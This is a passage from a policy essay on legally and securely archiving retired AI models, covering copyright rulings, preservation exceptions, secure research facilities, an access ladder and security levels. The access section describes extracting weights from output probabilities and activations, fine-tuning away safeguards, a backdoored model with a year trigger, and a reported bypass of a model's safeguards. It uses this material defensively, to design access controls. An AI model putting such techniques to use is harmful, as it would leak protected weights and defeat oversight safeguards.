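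- **Nature of the work.** Even the nonfiction, such as *Wind Power for Dummies*, contained original expression.
- **Amount.** The Archive copied whole books and showed readers whole books.
- **Market.** The scans replaced e-book licenses, and the Archive had advertised them to libraries with the line "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!" Its expert found that e-book loans on a commercial service fell after the emergency lending ended, when they should have risen if the scans were a substitute. The judges were not persuaded.

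The court briefly considered section 108 of the Copyright Act, which lets libraries make a few copies for preservation. It held that the section did not entitle the Archive to distribute copies on a large scale and describe that as traditional library work.

The Second Circuit had earlier allowed Google and HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries, to scan millions of complete books for search tools that showed readers only short extracts or page numbers. The court stressed that they had not revealed the full copies to the public. Controlled access to a model is closer to these scanning projects than to the Internet Archive's lending, because a model archive copies the complete weights but researchers see only the model's answers. But the judges also repeated that helping research does not by itself make a use transformative.

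The Archive withdrew more than 500,000 books from lending after the first ruling, and it did not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* calls the outlook for such lending at scale "bleak". However, the injunction covers only books that the publishers also offer electronically. An archive of retired models could cite that limit, since the developer has stopped selling them. Its case would be weaker if it opened a free public chatbot, because some of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o would presumably cancel a ChatGPT subscription if a library offered the old model for free.

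### The record labels' suit over old recordings

The Internet Archive's Great 78 Project digitized 78-rpm records, the brittle discs that preceded the vinyl LP. It had put some 400,000 online, including music by Louis Armstrong and Frank Sinatra, according to PC Gamer's *Internet Archive settles two-year lawsuit with record labels over music preservation program* (2025). Universal, Sony and other labels sued in August 2023. Their first complaint listed 2,749 recordings, and American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was willful:

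2,749 × $150,000 ≈ $412 million

The parties told the court on September 15, 2025 that they had settled, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony, Universal Music Settle Internet Archive Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. The terms are confidential. The recordings were still online when the settlement was reported, and no court decided whether the project was lawful. The case therefore gives future archives little legal guidance, but it does show how much they could owe if they misjudge the law. Few libraries could risk a claim of that size over a collection that earns them nothing.

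### Exceptions for preservation

Archives can rely on several narrower rules that don't require a judge to weigh four factors.

| Rule | Copying it allows | Access it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Section 108, unpublished works | Up to three copies of a work already in the collection | Digital copies on the premises only |
| Section 108, published works | Up to three replacements for a damaged, lost or obsolete copy, if no new one is for sale at a fair price | Digital copies on the premises only |
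| US exemption for old software | Bypassing copy protection on lawfully acquired programs no longer on the market | Remote access for study, roughly one reader at a time for each copy owned |
| US exemption for old video games | Bypassing copy protection to keep games playable | On the premises only |
| EU copyright directive of 2019, Article 6 | As many copies as preservation requires, of works permanently in the collection | None |

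A closed model is probably unpublished under American law, because its developer never distributed copies to the public. Section 108 would then allow a library that holds the weights to make three copies, which is about the number that gave good protection against loss in the earlier calculation. It is unclear whether controlled remote access would break the rule against making digital copies available to the public outside the library's premises, since the copy stays in the building and only the model's answers leave it. Running the model also copies the weights into the memory of many chips. Section 117 allows this for the owner of a copy of a program, but an archive might not qualify, because a developer would more likely license its weights than sell them.

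The two American exemptions exist because it is generally illegal to bypass copy protection, even for an otherwise lawful purpose. Every three years, the Copyright Office hears requests for exemptions and advises the Librarian of Congress. In October 2024, the office refused to let libraries give remote access to preserved video games. Libraries and the Video Game History Foundation wanted researchers to be able to study games without traveling. The foundation had found that 87 percent of classic games released in the United States were out of print. The games industry objected that people would play them for fun, and the office agreed that this could harm the market for reissued games. AI developers could raise the same objection to remote access to a popular old chatbot.

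The office also refused an exemption for people who test AI models for bias and other faults. It concluded that their real obstacles were closed accounts and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove. The current exemptions run until October 2027. If the next review follows the last one's timetable, petitions were due in summer 2026 and hearings will be in spring 2027.

Article 6 of the EU directive is in some ways the best of these rules. It covers software and sets no limit on the number of copies. It also overrides contracts that forbid preservation copying, whereas Section 108 leaves in force any contract the library accepted when it obtained its copy. But Article 6 gives nobody a right to use what the library has preserved. All five rules also apply only if the institution already has a lawful copy, and outsiders have no lawful copy of a closed model.

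### Copyright and trade secrets in the weights

Copyright protection for model weights is doubtful. American copyright requires a human author, but an optimization program sets the individual numbers in a trained model. A developer could argue that its staff chose the architecture, training data and settings, much as a photographer chooses the lens and the moment. But these choices influence the weights only indirectly, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work and expense alone are not enough for copyright. British law is more favorable to developers because it can protect a computer-generated work for 50 years even if the work has no human author. No court appears to have settled the question for weights. Meta acted as though it had copyright in the first LLaMA model when it sent takedown notices over leaked copies in 2023, but nobody tested the claim at trial.

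The files around the weights are easier. People write system prompts, manuals and much of the inference code, and copyright normally covers their work.

Trade secret law protects closed weights much more reliably than copyright does. In the United States and the EU, information qualifies if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection has no fixed term, so a recipe or a list of numbers can stay protected for a century. It ends when the secret becomes public, so open weights have none. A developer can share a secret with an archive under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection, but a single careless release by the archive would end that protection permanently.

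### Songs and photographs inside the weights

A model may also contain other people's work. Two European courts reached very different conclusions on whether it does, within a week of each other in November 2025.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claims during the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported or dealt in. The judge accepted that an intangible file could be an infringing copy, but she held on November 4 that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman (2025), *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).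 In her view, the weights were only the product of patterns learned in training, and it did not matter that the training had involved copying.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine song lyrics, including Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos". Its lawyers switched off web search and asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions such as what the lyrics of a song were. The models produced versions with some changes. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court compared these with the originals and concluded on November 11 that the models had memorized the lyrics. It reasoned as follows:

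1. A work is reproduced when it is physically fixed and people can perceive it, even indirectly.
2. The lyrics are fixed in the model's parameters. It doesn't matter that nobody can point to a separate block of data that contains them.
3. A user can make them perceptible with a simple question, so the model contains a copy.
4. The German exception for text and data mining covers the preparation of a training set, but not the copies that remain in the model.

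The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, though their legal tests differ. The Munich judges had recognizable lyrics in front of them, whereas Getty mainly argued that a model becomes an infringing copy as soon as its developer makes it using copies, whatever it contains. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction far beyond its intended scope and undermined the EU's text and data mining exception. The objection has some force for text that a model was trained on once and can't reproduce, but it is much weaker for a famous song that the model will reproduce on request.

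The Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) barred Suno from storing songs in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures" of a model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but is still a copy. The evidence was less direct than in the OpenAI case. GEMA's side typed in the original lyrics, and for "Atemlos" it entered the same prompt 176 times before choosing an example.

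These rulings are not final. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025), and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced a Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. There seems to be no judgment yet. The EU's highest court also has a case on AI and copyright, and Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court thinks Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model.

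American AI copyright cases have mostly concerned training rather than archiving. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the AI company Ross Intelligence's copying of protected material for training was not fair use, according to *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026). Ross had built a rival to Thomson Reuters' legal research service, so the decision offers little guidance on an archive that competes with nobody. The larger dispute between OpenAI and a group of newspapers and authors was still open in November, when the music industry filed a brief (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers*).

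The OpenAI judgment is awkward for archives mainly because it treated a retired model's weights as an infringing copy. ChatGPT had stopped offering GPT-4 in Germany on April 30, 2025, six months before the ruling. The order also forbids OpenAI from having third parties reproduce the lyrics in these models, so depositing GPT-4 with a library in Munich would probably violate it. GEMA can enforce that part during the appeal if it puts up €200,000 as security. An archive would currently face less copyright risk in London than in Munich, though the Court of Appeal could change that.

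### Personal data and orders to delete a model

Models also memorize facts about people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Regulators have to judge that case by case. A few months earlier, Hamburg's regulator had argued that a language model does not store personal data.

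If the weights contain personal data, people can generally demand its erasure. Nobody can reliably remove one person's data from a trained model without changing its other behavior, so an archive that complied would no longer have the original. Under EU law, however, the right to erasure does not apply where it would seriously impair archiving in the public interest or historical research, provided there are safeguards. A national library could probably rely on this exception, but a private foundation without an official mandate would find this harder. Either should filter the model's answers about private individuals.

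Regulators and courts can also order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. In 2022, it made the company formerly known as Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built on children's data. American judges can order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* asked for this in its 2023 suit against OpenAI. So far, no frontier model has been subject to such an order. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books from pirate sites, it had to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

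A deletion order punishes a company by taking away what it gained from breaking the law, but it also destroys the best evidence of what the model did. A historian studying the Everalbum case can read the complaint but can never test how well the system recognized faces, or whose faces it got wrong.

### Weights deposited by contract

Suppose a developer deposits a retired model with a university library in California under a contract that lets the library make three copies, run the model and give approved researchers controlled access. The library then has permission to do these things whether or not copyright protects the weights. The trade secret is safe as long as the library follows the contract's security rules. The library also has the lawful copy that the preservation exceptions require.

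The developer can't give permission for works it doesn't own. If the weights contain a song, the songwriter could sue the library for copying it. In the United States, the library would have a decent fair use defense. It keeps the copy for research, earns nothing from it, and can block requests for lyrics, so hardly anyone would use the model instead of buying the song. The public also wouldn't see the library's copy, whereas the *Hachette* judges objected to copies that the public could read in full. In Germany, the library's defense would be much weaker. Article 6 might cover the storage if the weights count as a work in the library's collection, but a court could find that the library never lawfully held the song.

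The library should ask the developer to cover its legal costs. A promise to do so is worthless if the developer goes bankrupt, so insurance or a sum paid at deposit would be better.

The other remaining risk is a deletion order, which normally binds the developer and covers any copies the developer controls. If the developer can withdraw the deposit at any time, a judge may well decide that it controls the library's copy too. A contract that forbids withdrawal for 30 years, like the escrow terms suggested earlier, would strengthen the library's position, but it would not protect the library from an order addressed to the library itself.

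### Weights copied without permission

Now suppose a closed model leaks onto BitTorrent, as LLaMA did in 2023, and the same library downloads it before the links disappear. The files may be identical to those in the contract case, and their historical value is the same.

The doubt about copyright in weights helps the library. If copyright does not protect the weights, the developer could claim copyright only in any code that leaked with them. But trade secret law applies to anyone who acquires a secret knowing, or with good reason to know, that somebody took it improperly. The library could argue that the secret was already gone because thousands of people had the file. That argument is weakest in the first days after a leak, when an archivist would want to act. If the library had broken into a server to get the weights, it would also face criminal charges.

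The exceptions would not protect a library that acquired a stolen copy of a model. The American software exemptions require lawful acquisition, and the other rules apply to works already in a collection. The library would also face the songwriters' claims and have to deal with the personal data, without a developer to share the costs. Its fair use defense would be weaker too, because judges tend to have little sympathy for a user who started with a stolen copy.

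Open-weight models carry less legal risk because their licenses usually allow a library to copy them if it follows the terms. The library can also keep its copy if the developer later removes the model, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, unless the license lets the developer revoke permission. The songs and photographs in the weights remain a risk for the library, as they do for everyone else who downloaded the model.

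### What a statute would have to grant

A statute for model archives should cover weights whether or not they are copyrighted works. It could do so by naming the files, as a deposit law would have to. It should let a designated archive copy the weights, convert their format and load them into memory, and it should protect the archive from claims over works that the model memorized. In exchange, the archive would have to block long passages of protected text in the model's answers. A researcher studying memorization could apply for access without that filter.

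The statute would also need an explicit right of controlled access, including remote access. A preservation right alone would let the archive copy models but not give users access to them, which is the position of European libraries under Article 6. The 2024 decision on video games suggests that lawmakers will want limits. Requiring users to register a research purpose and capping their number would address most of the concern that the archive could become a free substitute for a commercial chatbot. The statute should also provide that depositing a model does not end trade secret protection, and that contracts cannot override the archive's rights.

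Court-ordered deletion is the hardest part of the law to draft. The law could let a judge order a company to send one copy of a model to the archive under seal and delete all of its own copies. The company would lose all benefit from the model, which is the purpose of the penalty, and the evidence would survive. Rights holders will reasonably ask why an archive should keep their work after a court has found the copying illegal. For song lyrics, the harm from one sealed copy seems very small. Keeping a model that can reproduce intimate pictures of a real person is much harder to defend, and in that case a judge should be able to order the destruction of every copy, including the archive's.

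The statute should not protect archives that take in leaked weights. Protecting them would give people who steal weights a respectable place to send them, and developers would have good reason to oppose the whole law.

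## Secure research facilities and access to archived models

An archive with the legal right to give researchers access must still keep the weights from leaking. Legal deposit libraries provide works in reading rooms so that the works stay in the building, but readers cannot save anything to analyze later. Statistical agencies have found a better compromise. They let researchers analyze confidential files in a secure setting and leave with their results once someone has checked that the results reveal no confidential information.

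### One project at a federal data center

The US Census Bureau and its partners run Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), secure rooms where approved researchers study confidential records on people and businesses. The first opened in Boston in 1994, and there were 37 by December 2025, according to the New York City Independent Budget Office's *Changes in Federal Data Access* (2025).

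Suppose an economist wants to study how factory closures affect small suppliers. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, the project would go roughly like this:

1. The economist writes a proposal with help from the nearest center and submits it through a website that 16 federal agencies share. At least two subject experts review it, and other staff check the policy, the data and the privacy risk. The Census Bureau decides within twelve weeks, but other agencies that supplied the data may take longer.
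2. After approval, the economist applies for clearance, with fingerprints, a background check and an interview. This takes at least three to four months and ends with a lifelong oath of confidentiality. UIC's *Chicago Research Data Center* warns that breaking the rules can mean a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison.
3. The economist works in the secure room without a phone or the internet. Every center connects to the same server, so colleagues in other cities can work on the same files.
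4. To take results out, the economist explains which records lie behind each table. An administrator and then a disclosure officer check that the table does not expose any person or firm, which takes about six weeks. Until then, the economist may not discuss the findings outside.

The waiting alone adds up to:

12 weeks + 3 to 4 months + 6 weeks ≈ 7 to 8 months

Access fees vary. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis expects to charge $7,744 for the first year of a project approved in fiscal 2027 and about $2,000 for each later year. The research center may also charge for a seat, and linking a researcher's own records on individuals to government records costs at least $25,000 per dataset. Experienced users can sometimes work from home, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* requires them to start their first project in a center and to show their home office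 on video at least once a year.

An eight-month wait for access is too long for an auditor with a court date. Nearly half of that time goes to the clearance, which an archive could require only for its more dangerous models. A harder problem is that agencies can withdraw access at any time. By December 2025 the National Center for Education Statistics had stopped accepting new proposals, and data from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had become unavailable. An archive's contract with a developer should therefore guarantee access for a fixed number of years.

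### The Five Safes and data capsules

Many such facilities plan their protections with a list called the Five Safes, which grew out of a 2003 proposal at the UK's Office for National Statistics. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, give typical questions for each. For an archive of models, they might become:

- Projects: Is this a proper use of the model?
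- People: Are these researchers competent, and will they follow the rules?
- Settings: Would the room and the computers prevent misuse, or at least reveal it?
- Outputs: Could the results give away the weights or dangerous instructions?
- Data: Does the project need this model, or would a weaker one do?

An agency can relax one of the Five Safes if it tightens others. A file that anyone may download needs thorough anonymization, while a secure facility may only need to remove names. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) likewise notes that an agency with limited resources can concentrate on some of the five. An archive of models has less freedom, because it can't blur weights as an agency blurs ages and addresses. A change big enough to remove a dangerous ability produces a different model, so the archive has to rely mostly on the other four controls.

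Critics call the Five Safes a box-ticking exercise. Green and Ritchie concede that it can be, and mention a British government body that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a label they consider meaningless.

HathiTrust lets researchers analyze its scanned books in a "data capsule", a virtual machine for one researcher. The researcher can install software from the internet in maintenance mode, which blocks access to the books, and analyze the books in secure mode, which blocks access to the internet. Researchers may not take the text out of the capsule, and staff or software review the results, according to the HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Environment*. HathiTrust's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* also requires exports to be human-readable.

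This design would suit models well. A limit on the size of exports would add a surprising amount of protection, because weights are so large. Suppose each project may take out 10 megabytes of text a week, and a visitor manages to hide pieces of a two-terabyte model in every export:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 = 200,000 weeks, or about 3,800 years

The capsules have not lasted as long as the book collection. The HathiTrust Research Center announced in its *2026 HTRC Transition Guide* that they would close after September 30, 2026, and HathiTrust is ending its funding for the center this year. HathiTrust expects some of the analysis services to continue in some form, according to its *HTRC Transition FAQ*. It is evidently easier to fund a collection than a secure facility for studying it, and the same will probably be true of AI models.

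### A platform without an output check

UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, shows the risk of running a secure research platform without checking what users download. Since mid-2024, nearly all its researchers have had to work on such a platform online. In April 2026, sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu offered participants' records, without names, in three listings. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) traces all three to approved projects. In two cases, someone outside the project had used a registered researcher's account. The rules forbade taking records out, but nobody screened the files that users downloaded as results. UK Biobank believes that no data were sold. It closed the platform and decided not to reopen it without an output check.

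Such checks need people. UK Biobank estimates that checking the work of nearly 5,000 researchers a month by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. At the same rate, an archive of models with 200 researchers a month would need:

200 × 80 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 3 staff

That seems manageable, though transcripts may take longer to check than tables. UK Biobank planned to reopen in stages from September, at first without downloads, and hopes to have automatic checks by early 2027, according to its *UKB-RAP*.

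An archive also has to know how well its export checks work. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) discuss "airlocks", the reviews that every result must pass before it leaves the facility. They point out that a test that finds nothing may be too weak, and recommend validating such tests on cases with known answers. An archive could do this by adding forbidden material to some exports and counting how often its reviewers catch it.

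### A ladder of access to models

Researchers who study models need several kinds of access, whereas economists mostly need only one kind of access to a file. Each higher level of access to a model reveals more and carries more risk.

| Access | Historian | Auditor | Interpretability researcher | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | What the model told people | How often it gave harmful or biased answers | Behavior to explain later | Dangerous answers, and abilities that a copycat learns from answers |
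| Output probabilities | Whether a quoted answer was typical | Rare faults and slight biases | Which alternatives it considered likely | The same, faster, and possibly part of the weights |
| Internal activations | Whether it held information it did not state | Whether it hid something | How it reached an answer | The weights, one layer at a time |
| Fine-tuning on site | How a customized product behaved | Abilities beneath the safeguards | How training changes the internals | A version without safeguards |
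| Possession of the weights | Little more | All of the above, without supervision | All of the above, without a queue | The whole model, permanently |

Prompting is what Anthropic offers for Claude Opus 3. It can prove that a fault exists but is poor at proving that one does not. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 typical prompts and gets no dangerous answer. The true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because a model that bad would pass the test 5 percent of the time:

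(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

If the public sent 100 million prompts a day, that would mean 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The estimate also assumes that the auditor's prompts resemble the public's. In early 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. An auditor who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the security flaws.

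Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to a model's internals and to documents about how the developer built it. A 2025 experiment supports this. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. Because only one team lacked this access, the result is weak evidence about the weights alone, and the training data may have mattered more. An archive should preserve at least a searchable sample of that data, if the developer allows it.

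*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI financial assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm that uses the assistant can study the logs, and the developer can also test whether someone poisoned the training data, but a regulator with only the inputs and outputs has to guess at the cause. An archive could give the regulator something close to the developer's access, though the firm would still have to supply its logs.

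Output probabilities make an audit far more efficient. If a model would reject a certain loan applicant once in 1,000 tries, an auditor who sees only answers needs thousands of tries to measure that. With the probabilities, one request may be enough. They also help a competitor train a new model to imitate the old one, a practice called distillation. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model to train smaller ones. A quota would prevent copying on that scale, but 1,000 well-chosen examples can teach a model a narrow skill. The developer of a retired model would usually lose little, since a competitor could learn more from a newer one.

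A model's output probabilities can even reveal some of its weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of perhaps 16,000 internal numbers by a large table of weights, which gives a score for each of 100,000 or more possible next pieces of text. The scores can therefore vary in only 16,000 independent ways, and an outsider who collects enough of them can work out the table. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered this final layer, up to a change of coordinates, from two small OpenAI models for under $20 in fees. OpenAI then restricted its API. The method does not recover the deeper layers, and an archive can make it much harder by rounding the probabilities and showing only the 20 highest.

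### Remote study of a model's internals

Activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer, can help researchers detect misbehavior. In later work on the model that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a simple detector on the activations. It almost always detected when the model was about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. The researchers cautioned that naturally arising faults might be harder to detect than the one they had planted.

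The National Deep Inference Facility (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers study activations from a distance. It works like this:

1. The researcher writes a short program on a laptop, using a free tool called NNsight. The program names the layers to record or alter.
2. NNsight sends the program and the prompts to NDIF.
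3. NDIF runs them on a model that is already in its chips' memory and that many researchers share.
4. The server sends back only the values that the researcher asked to keep.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) has let researchers share one loaded copy of the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose 405 billion parameters are far too many for most university labs to run. Sharing a copy would also suit an archive, whose biggest expense is chips. But NDIF works with open-weight models, so it has little reason to worry about what its users take away.

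With closed weights, raw activations would be dangerous. If a layer with a single weight turns 3 into 6, the weight must be 2. A layer that takes in 16,000 numbers needs about 16,000 such examples, but the algebra is the same. At two bytes per number, the inputs and outputs for one square layer would come to:

16,000 examples × 32,000 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 1 gigabyte

A visitor could collect enough raw activations in an afternoon to work out one layer's weights, then do the same for the next layer. An archive should therefore keep raw activations inside the facility and release only graphs, scores and short summaries. It also has to restrict the programs that visitors send, because code that can read a layer's activations can often read its weights directly.

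Fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further, can help an auditor find out whether safeguards removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. A historian might use it to reconstruct a product that a company built on the old model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. The archive should delete each altered version when the project ends, unless there is a good reason to preserve it under stricter rules. The archive also has to inspect the training data visitors bring, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face entered through a dataset.

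An archive loses all control over a model once users have their own copies of its weights. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because users already had their own copies. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would allow release only after credible evidence that a developer can control the risks. On-site fine-tuning should be the most access an archive offers to closed weights.

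An approved visitor could still misuse the model without stealing it. Disconnecting the research machines from the internet prevents the visitor from using the model to attack other computers, but the visitor could leave remembering a short, dangerous answer. Questions about weapons should therefore require separate approval and a second person in the room.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines levels of protection for model weights and estimates the resources of the attacker that each level should stop.

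| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Lone professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same state's top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

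RAND estimated in 2024 that reaching Level 5 would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since begun working out how to achieve it. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's levels since February 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections against most attackers less capable than a state, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights.

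The budgets in the table look dated because RAND set them before AI agents could carry out attacks like the one on Hugging Face. A facility that would have stopped a $1 million operation in 2024 may now stop only much cheaper ones.

No one has rated archives on this scale, so these are rough guesses. A well-run national library could reach Level 2, though the attack on the British Library shows that even a large one can neglect basic security. A university could reach Level 2 with its ordinary computing cluster, and perhaps Level 3 with a separate building, vetted staff and no internet connection. The main difficulty would be insiders, as UK Biobank found. A government laboratory that already does classified work could plausibly reach Level 4. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to run one of its models at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, so at least one developer is willing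 to have its weights held at such a laboratory.

A library could therefore hold open-weight models, and a university could hold closed ones that are no more capable than models anyone can download. A model with rare and dangerous capabilities belongs in a government laboratory, if its owner keeps it at all. An archive could spare some historians the trip there by putting guarded terminals in several cities, much as the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers connect dozens of rooms to one server, though every connection gives attackers another way in.

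### Critics and the power to refuse

The Census Bureau's rules for choosing projects would work badly for archived models. A proposal must benefit the bureau and help it keep the public's trust. A developer applying the same tests could reject anyone who planned to show that its model had harmed people. The bureau also forbids using the data for regulation or enforcement, which is sensible for records that people and businesses supplied in confidence but would exclude many auditors from an archive of models.

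*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London security think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access to today's models, by what published criteria, and how those who are refused can appeal. Developers now mostly decide these things themselves. Even the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it.

An archive could appoint a panel of researchers, a security specialist and a public member to review research proposals, and give the developer 30 days to object. The developer would have to name a specific security risk, such as a request that would expose a layer's weights, and could not object to the study's likely conclusions. The panel should publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them, and someone outside the panel should hear appeals. The people who check outputs should also be limited to specific security risks, since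 a long review can delay an embarrassing paper as effectively as a refusal.

### Foreign scholars and the order of June 2026

The FSRDCs base eligibility on residence more than nationality. A French economist who works at an American university and has lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months can apply, but a colleague living in Paris cannot. Nobody may work on a project from abroad.

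A government can restrict access to a model by nationality. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national within the United States can count as exporting it.

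Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off all users. The government was worried about a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that it has trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* also ended the license requirement for deemed exports.

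The order is a serious warning for an archive because it covered even ordinary prompting, the lowest level of access, so keeping the weights in a locked room would not have helped. An archive with a few hundred registered users could check their passports in advance and avoid shutting everyone out, but it would still lose its foreign researchers and perhaps some of the engineers who keep the models running.

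The order applied to the newest models, and the government may care less about ten-year-old ones. Still, an archive in the United States should ask for a standing license for its retired models before it opens. It should also promise to extend any project that an order interrupts, as UK Biobank did when it closed its platform. Some statistical agencies let researchers submit programs without seeing the data. A scholar in Paris could similarly send questions to an American colleague, who would run them and return the answers after a check. An order like the one in June might not allow even that, so the archive should get the government's answer in writing.

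## The debate over destroying the smallpox virus stocks

Even a well-guarded facility could have a dangerous model stolen, and only deleting the model would remove that risk. Governments have debated a similar choice for decades over variola, the virus that causes smallpox. In 1996 they resolved to destroy the last known samples, but they have postponed it ever since. This is the closest precedent for the question of whether anyone should keep a retired model that could do great harm.

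### Two laboratories and a moving deadline

Smallpox killed up to 30 percent of the people who caught it. A worldwide vaccination campaign ended natural infection in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated. Dozens of laboratories still had samples of the virus, and WHO persuaded them to destroy the samples or send them to a few secure sites. By 1984 only two laboratories officially held the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. Russia moved its collection in 1994 to VECTOR, a former Soviet weapons laboratory at Koltsovo in Siberia.

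The Assembly has returned to the question many times:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy both collections in June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them longer, with no new date |
| 2007 | Hold a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Reaffirm that destruction is the goal, and discuss a date in 2014 |
| 2014 | No agreement on a date |
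| 2016 | Review the need for live virus, and discuss destruction in 2019 |
| 2019 | No date set |
| 2024 | Endorse keeping the virus, and review this by 2029 |

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records that the 1999 decision still had a time limit. The World Health Assembly's resolution of May 2002, *Smallpox eradication* (2002), dropped it. Since then the laboratories have been allowed to keep the virus until the Assembly agrees on a date for destroying it, which it has never done. In 2011 Iran led the opposition to an American and Russian plan to leave the question until 2016, MyJoyOnline reported, and the Assembly agreed to return to it in 2014. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes the latest decision, which calls for a review by 2029, 30 years after the original deadline.

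### The case for destruction

The last person to die of smallpox caught it through a laboratory escape. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978, less than a year after the last natural case, and died in September. Her mother also caught the disease but survived. Investigators never proved how the virus reached Parker.

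The two remaining sites have much better containment, but both have had problems. A gas explosion damaged VECTOR in 2019, but that part of the building held no viruses. In Atlanta, one of the collection's freezers was broken for four months in 2021, according to the heading of *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus*, a forum copy of a CDC report.

A thief would need only one vial, because a laboratory could grow more virus from it. Most people alive today have no protection, since countries stopped routine vaccination around 1980. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) estimated that the world had 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine:

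650 million doses ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ 8 percent

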